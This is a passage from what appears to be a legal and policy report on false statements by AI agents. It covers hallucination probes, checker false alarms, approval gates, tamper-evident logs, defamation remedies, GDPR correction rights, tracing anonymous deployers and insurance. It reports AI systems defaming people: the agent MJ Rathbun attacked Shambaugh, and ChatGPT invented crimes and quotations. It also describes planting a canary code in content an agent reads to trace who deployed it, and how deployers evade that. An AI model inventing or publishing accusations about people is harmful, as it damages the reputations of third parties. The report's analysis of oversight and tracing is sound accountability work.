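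Detecting a problem does not give the software a way to fix it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports an experiment on seven models in which a probe could detect a warning sign before the model wrote its first word. The researchers then tried to push the model's internal activity away from the pattern linked to hallucination, but this corrected none of the errors. A deployer could use such a signal to hold a message or send the agent back to its sources, but not to correct a sentence automatically.

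Stopping the model whenever the signal is high also blocks correct answers. When Obeso and colleagues did this on a quiz, they lost about half of the correct answers in order to achieve a meaningful reduction in false ones. The tradeoff may be better for an agent that writes promotional emails, because a pitch is still usable without the doubtful detail.

### False alarms and tired reviewers

Whether a checker is worth having depends partly on how many false messages the agent writes. Suppose a checker catches 90 per cent of false messages and wrongly holds 10 per cent of true ones. The same checker produces very different results for two agents that each write 300 messages:

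| | Half the messages are false | 1 per cent are false |
|---|---|---|
| False messages written | 150 | 3 |
| False messages held | 135 | 2.7 |
| True messages held | 15 | 29.7 |
| Share of held messages that are false | 90% | about 8% |
| False messages sent | 15 | 0.3 |

The first agent resembles those in the AI Village, where most of the 300 attempted emails contained errors. Its reviewer finds something wrong in nine out of ten held messages, but 15 false messages are still sent, so the deployer should probably stop the agent rather than just filter its messages. The second agent is much more accurate, but its reviewer reads about eleven true messages for every false one. For even half of the held messages to be false, the checker would have to hold fewer than 1 in 100 true messages.

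Research on other jobs suggests that people checking an agent's claims may miss errors when errors are rare, and may dismiss warnings out of habit. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 image in 100 did. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of the drug safety alerts from their prescribing software. Many of those overrides were justified, and that is how people learn to click past warnings. Yao is concerned that users may also get used to confirmation requests from AI agents, and wants controlled experiments to test this.

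A deployer can measure how often a reviewer misses false claims by slipping a few messages with known falsehoods into the queue and counting how many the reviewer approves. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags.

It would also help to know how often a given model makes things up about people, but developers publish little on this. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* reports April 2025 hallucination rates of 16 per cent for o1, 33 per cent for o3 and 48 per cent for o4-mini on PersonQA, OpenAI's test of questions about people. Those models are now old, and two Stanford researchers have complained that OpenAI's technical report on the newer GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations (Fortune, 2026).

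*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a direct test for defamation, in which the developers of an open-weight model tried to get it to accept a nonexistent lawsuit as real and to write false biographies of identifiable private people. The model almost always rejected the lawsuit, except in a language with little training data, and it usually refused to write the biographies. These results are reassuring about chatbots, but an agent may be given an ordinary instruction such as "Find us new customers", which contains nothing for the model to refuse.

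### Approval gates and records

Only a person who can judge a claim should be able to approve it. The owner of the appointment company can reject "Firm X is our partner" in seconds. An outside reviewer who doesn't know the owner's business partners needs to see the claim, the evidence and the label side by side. Otherwise, approval will mean little more than that the sentence sounded plausible.

Yao would require confirmation before any high-risk act, meaning one that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences. Every email to a stranger affects a third party and is hard to take back, so a strict reading would send all 10,000 emails to the owner and cause the fatigue that makes approval gates fail. A narrower rule would hold a message only if it accuses a named person or organisation, claims a relationship that is not on the confirmed list,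 or contains another claim that the check could not support. The list produces few false alarms because most businesses know who their partners are.

An agent that runs for weeks needs permission more than once. Yao points out that a prompt at setup does little once the agent starts acting on its own, and suggests renewing permissions and limiting the number of tool calls between checks.

For each message, the deployer should keep the final text, the claims extracted from it, the evidence and its date, the labels, and the name of whoever approved it. Yao adds the prompts, tool calls and permissions, in a form that reveals tampering. One way is to give each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that if someone changes an old entry, the codes no longer match. But someone who controls the only copy could recalculate all the codes, so an outside party should hold some of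 them.

If the records are missing, Yao would let a court assume that they would have weakened the case of whoever controlled the logging, or make that party prove its case. Either rule would matter in a dispute like Shambaugh's, where the deployer has released no logs.

Good records can help or harm a deployer. A written confirmation from Firm X, stored before the email went out, would give an English deployer the reasonable grounds for belief that the Misrepresentation Act requires. But if the software labels an accusation "contradicted" and the owner clicks "send anyway", a public figure suing for defamation in the United States would have unusually direct evidence that a person had doubted the statement. If nobody opened the warning, the claimant would instead have to argue about what a careless deployer should have known.

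### Could a court require such checks?

Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for the developers of agents, with four duties:

- confirmation gates before high-risk acts;
- clear information about sources and uncertainty whenever someone may rely on the agent's recommendation;
- regular checks that the agent is still pursuing its user's goal, which can include checking sources before it makes a factual claim;
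- logs that reveal tampering.

A court could apply this standard without deciding what a reasonable language model would have written, because it can find out fairly easily whether a product has a gate or a log. But a developer could satisfy the first duty with a box that every user clicks through, so a court should also ask how many false messages reviewers stop.

Negligence law might reach a similar result without adopting Yao's standard, by weighing the cost of each check against the harm it would probably prevent. Niwa and colleagues spent about $7.50 per claim on professional annotators. At that price, checking 300 emails with five claims each would cost $11,250, and a court is unlikely to demand that of a small company selling appointment software. Checking the claim "Firm X is our partner" against a list of real partners costs almost nothing once the list exists.

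The law could therefore require some of these checks before others. The confirmed list and the gate for accusations are cheap to build and require no new research. Internal probes are a poor candidate for a legal requirement for now, since Obeso and colleagues consider their own too unreliable for practical use. Automatic fact-checking falls in between. A claimant's expert could testify that such tools exist and would have caught the error, and the defendant's expert could reply that they also hold back many true messages.

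The developer and the deployer would have different duties. Only the deployer knows who its partners are, but it may have no way to intercept an email unless the developer built one in. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that defamation law will hold a model's creator liable if a defective design led to the publication. The claim against the agent software's developer is stronger if the software has no feature for holding outgoing messages until they are checked. If the software has that feature and the deployer turned it off, most of the blame moves to the deployer.

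Even an accepted standard would help private claimants more than public figures. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the US Supreme Court confirmed that failing to investigate does not by itself prove actual malice, but held that deliberately avoiding the truth can. A deployer who never installed a checker would probably be safe from a celebrity's claim on that ground, but one who switched a checker off because it kept flagging the agent's stories about that celebrity might not be.

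## Correcting a false claim, finding the deployer and paying for the harm

An organisation that discovers a false claim about itself should save the evidence before trying to get the claim removed, because deleting a page can destroy the proof of what it said. If an agent's blog says that Firm X defrauds dentists, Firm X should save the whole page with its address and the date. A clinic that received the claim by email should keep the original message, because its technical headers show which servers handled it. Firm X should also ask the host to keep the account and login records, since many services delete these after a while. According to The Shamblog, Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete MJ Rathbun's account, so that a public record of the attack would survive.

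Firm X should then write to the deployer and the host, quoting the exact words and attaching evidence that they are false. A specific notice may later help to prove fault, but a general complaint such as "Your AI is lying about us" would not, because the deployer could not tell which sentence to check.

A host can take down a page that contains a false claim. Nobody can recall an email that a clinic has already read, but the deployer can find the recipients in the agent's sent folder and send each of them a correction. A person should at least read the correction before it goes out. The deployer also has to correct the agent's notes.

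English law gives deployers a reason to cooperate. Under the Defamation Act 1996, a publisher can offer a correction, an apology and compensation. If the claimant refuses, the offer is a defence unless the publisher knew, or had reason to believe, that the statement referred to the claimant and was both false and defamatory. A deployer who never read the post may well qualify for this defence, which is one of the few ways that not reading a post helps a defendant in England.

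### The quotations Shambaugh never gave

Two days after MJ Rathbun's attack, the news site Ars Technica published an article about it that attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never said or written. Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, blocks AI tools from reading it. He suggests that someone at Ars asked a chatbot for quotations and that the chatbot made some up when it couldn't open the page, much as ChatGPT had invented the lawsuit against Walters.

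Ars Technica admitted in its *Editor's Note* (2026) on 15 February that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations. The site withdrew the article, and TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the reporter lost their job. Shambaugh considered this an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the publisher cared about its reputation.

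But the withdrawal led some readers to conclude, wrongly, that the attack itself had not happened as Ars described it. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state exactly why it had retracted the article, according to The Shamblog. A retraction that identifies the false words helps the person they concern more than a blank page does.

The agent's post stayed online after its apology. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the GitHub discussion. His estimate is an impression, and a reader could think he was wrong to reject the code without believing anything false about him. Still, it suggests that a correction works best on the same page as the claim. Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack writing his own account, and believes this contained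 the damage.

### Deleting a post and correcting a model

A model usually has no stored copy of its false statements that could be deleted the way a web page can. It generates them again whenever a prompt makes them likely, and a hallucination may have no source that anyone could take down.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. ChatGPT invented the crimes, but the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) notes in its complaint that the reply correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons.

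The quickest fix is to block the person's name. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely said that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery that he had in fact exposed. Hood threatened to sue, and OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) found that ChatGPT ended the conversation whenever anyone mentioned Hood or any of several other people. Such a filter also blocks true statements and affects everyone with the same name. OpenAI's software once blocked "David Mayer" by mistake, so a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. One researcher deliberately stopped a chat by hiding the name in an image.

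The filters did not apply to OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to reach its models. For agents, this was the more important finding, because many of them run through an API of this kind. An agent could therefore have kept accusing Hood of bribery while the filters blocked his name on the ChatGPT website.

Web search can help too. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that ChatGPT stopped repeating the story about Holmen, and that noyb attributes the change to ChatGPT's internet access. This works only if the model searches and finds accurate pages, and in Shambaugh's case a search might find the agent's attack.

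A developer can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples, so that it answers questions about Holmen correctly. But the model may still get a question wrong when it is worded differently from those examples. Fine-tuning also doesn't change other companies' models or weights that people have already downloaded.

Removing someone's data from future training is a limited remedy because it leaves existing models unchanged. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns a person who had asked OpenAI for all the data about them used in training. OpenAI explained that it has no index of its training data by person, so it could search for an email address but not find every passage about someone. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. This would do little for Holmen,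 because a model could call him a murderer even if no document in its training data did.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction or deletion | One published text | Copies, the agent's notes and the model |
| Name filter | One product's answers | Other products; it also blocks true statements and namesakes |
| Web search | Answers for which the model searches | The model's own tendency to invent the claim |
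| Fine-tuning or retraining | One developer's new model | Other developers' models and old downloaded copies |

### The right to accuracy in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected. The organisation that controls the data must keep it accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors. The person does not have to prove carelessness or damage to their reputation, so they can have even a wrong birthday corrected. The organisation must also tell everyone who received the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If an agent has emailed a false claim, telling the recipients about the correction could help the person more than deleting the claim.

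noyb has tested the right against OpenAI twice, so far without a decision. The first complaint, in April 2024, was about a date of birth that ChatGPT got wrong. OpenAI said that it could block certain prompts but not correct the data. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, shows that the Austrian regulator attempted conciliation and later found that the case was not its alone to decide. The Irish regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of the group's cases, still showed it as pending two years and five months after filing.

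noyb filed the second complaint, Holmen's, in Norway in March 2025. It asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, to restrict the use of Holmen's data in the meantime, and to consider a fine. The Irish regulator now leads this case too, and noyb listed it as pending after a year and eight months. An article from the Cross-Border Data Forum suggests that OpenAI setting up an Irish company in 2024 may have slowed other European investigations of ChatGPT, because EU procedure then makes the Irish regulator the lead.

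The regulators may first have to decide whether the right applies. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that an invented statement about an identifiable person may or may not be personal data, depending on whether it appears factual or fictional. On that test, the murder story about Holmen should count as personal data, since ChatGPT gave it in answer to a factual question.

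Companies and charities have no such right, because the GDPR protects only living people. Heifer's Senior Director could demand a correction of the email that said they had tested the benefits tool, if it identified them. Heifer itself could not use the GDPR to correct the claim that it had validated the tool, and would have to rely on national law, as the publisher did in Munich. The GDPR also has geographical limits, so it would probably not apply to an American hobbyist whose agent attacks another American.

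### Finding an anonymous deployer

If the deployer is anonymous, the claimant can ask a court to make a platform disclose what it knows about them. In the United States, the claimant sues a "John Doe" and then asks for a subpoena, an order to hand over records. Section 230 may protect the platform from paying damages, but does not normally excuse it from answering a subpoena.

American courts also protect anonymous speech, so a claimant has to do more than allege defamation to identify a poster. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court required claimants to try to notify the anonymous poster and to produce enough evidence to survive summary judgment. It excused public figures from proving actual malice at this stage, because it is hard to show what a poster knew without knowing who the poster is. Other states use different tests. English courts can order disclosure from anyone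 involved in wrongdoing, even innocently, under *Norwich Pharmacal v Customs and Excise* (1974).

One order may not be enough. GitHub might know only an email address and the internet address from which the account logged in. The claimant would then need an order against the email or internet provider, and even that won't identify a deployer who used a false name and a service that keeps no logs. A company that rented out the agent's computer or model is often a better target because it may have a record of who paid. The time limit for suing keeps running during the search, and for defamation it is only a year in England and California.

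The claimant may not know which model company to ask. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to find out while the agent is still active:

1. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive code, such as "RMA-7T4Q19", in a message or web page that the agent is about to read.
2. The agent's software sends the text, including the code, to the company that hosts the model.
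3. The investigator asks model companies to search their logs for the code within a short period.
4. The company that finds it can identify the customer's account.

In tests, this method worked almost every time when the deployer was not trying to hide. A deployer who wants to hide can use software to reword incoming text before the model sees it. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues hide the signal in content the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of subject and tone, so that removing the signal also makes the agent worse at that task.

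The method needs cooperation from model companies and does not work if the deployer runs a model on their own machine. It also cannot trace an agent that sends one email and never reads the reply. Even when it works, the claimant will usually need a court order to learn the account holder's name.

Anyone can claim to be an agent's deployer, so even a confession needs checking. Shambaugh asked MJ Rathbun's deployer to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. That would prove that the sender controlled the account without revealing their name.

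### Registering agents, and the cost to privacy

Several governments would prefer to link agents to people in advance. Estonia has drafted a plan for an "agent code" that authorities could trace to a person through a shared register. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the government has limited the first stage to one agent per individual and excluded companies. Experts warned that the register could create security risks and still fail to achieve its aims.

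In the United States, a draft bill from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) would have companies that provide agents register with the FTC. Large platforms could shut out agents from unregistered providers. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* presents the register as a way to establish human ownership of agents. But a register of providers would not name an agent's deployer, and it is unclear who would register an open-source program somebody installs at home. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill, S. 5051, would also have a federal standards agency identify ways to verify an agent's identity and actions. The firm lists liability for an agent's mistakes among the questions the bill leaves open.

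Srinivasan (2026) argues that lawmakers should require traceability before courts have to improvise, because agents from different companies increasingly work on the same task. Knowing who deployed the last agent would not reveal which agent introduced the false claim.

A permanent identifier can reduce the privacy of an agent's owner by linking records of what the agent does. If the same agent books a medical appointment, applies for a job and comments on a political blog, anyone who combines the records learns a lot about one person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests cryptographic proofs that let an agent show it has permission to do something without revealing its identity, but describes them as hard to fit into existing systems. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that internet standards groups discussed agent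 identity at a recent meeting in San Francisco, and asks why people want to identify agents.

Firm X needs an owner's name only after an agent has harmed it with a false claim, so other people's agents need not display their owners' names all the time. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system built on this principle, which was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. One government body knows who a person is, and another knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym. Businesses see neither record, and an investigator needs both to trace an agent to its owner.

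He and colleagues, who helped to build the system, admit that a state able to compel both bodies can unmask anyone. The protection therefore depends on the courts and officials who control access. An agent without the credential can also still use online services that don't ask for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether agent identity schemes would work at scale.

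### Injunctions, and judgments that nobody pays

Once it has identified a defendant, Firm X could probably get an injunction against the flattering claim "Firm X is our partner" sooner than against the accusation "Firm X defrauds dentists". American judges rarely ban an alleged libel before trial, because of the First Amendment, although many will ban its repetition after a court has found it false. Misleading advertising has much less protection, and under the Lanham Act a claimant who is likely to win also benefits from a presumption that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

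English judges usually refuse to grant an injunction before trial if the defendant intends to prove the statement true. A deployer that doesn't know where the agent got its accusation would have trouble honestly saying it intends to do so. An injunction binds the deployer, not the software. If the agent repeats the claim in other words, the deployer may be in contempt of court, so the safest way to comply is to block every mention of Firm X or switch the agent off.

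A deployer who ignores the lawsuit will probably lose by default, but the post may stay up. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won a default judgment over Yelp reviews, but California's Supreme Court held that Section 230 prevented the courts from ordering Yelp to delete them. English courts can order a website's operator to remove a statement after the claimant has won against its author.

If the deployer lives abroad, the claimant may have to ask a court there to enforce the judgment. The SPEECH Act of 2010 bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as American law does, or the defendant would have lost in America too. Firm X could win in London without proving fault and then have to prove fault in Texas to collect any money. An international convention on enforcing judgments applies in the EU and the UK,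 but it excludes defamation.

No treaty helps against a deployer with no money, so before suing, Firm X should find out whether the deployer has insurance.

### What business insurance covers

Standard American business liability policies include Coverage B, for "personal and advertising injury", which normally covers libel and false statements that disparage another firm's products, unless the business knew they were false. A company whose agent accused Firm X of fraud could therefore often expect its insurer to pay for a lawyer and any damages. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) calls this "silent" coverage, because the policy doesn't mention AI.

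Invented endorsements were harder to insure even before AI. Coverage B usually excludes trademark infringement, which may rule out a false association claim. Its cover for disparagement does not apply when a company only exaggerates the merits of its own software.

New optional exclusions for 2026 could end the silent coverage. The Insurance Services Office writes standard wording that many American insurers use. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) removes Coverage B for any injury "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a system trained on data that can create content such as text. That definition covers practically every AI agent. The form makes no exception for text that a person has approved, so even a careful deployer could lose its cover. A second form adds bodily injury and property damage to the exclusion. A third applies only to those two kinds of harm from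 products, so it does not affect defamation claims.

Insurers choose whether to add these forms, and in July 2026 nobody knew how many would. Some may charge extra for AI risks instead. The broker Gallagher says the exclusions have begun to appear in general liability policies, according to Insurance News.

The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for other kinds of business policy, including those that cover professional mistakes. It also applies when a policyholder fails to notice AI-generated content from somebody else. A publisher whose policy has that exclusion might have no cover if it printed a freelancer's article without noticing that a chatbot had invented the quotations.

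Business insurance would probably not have helped Shambaugh, because MJ Rathbun's deployer was apparently a private individual. American home insurance typically covers libel only as an optional extra.
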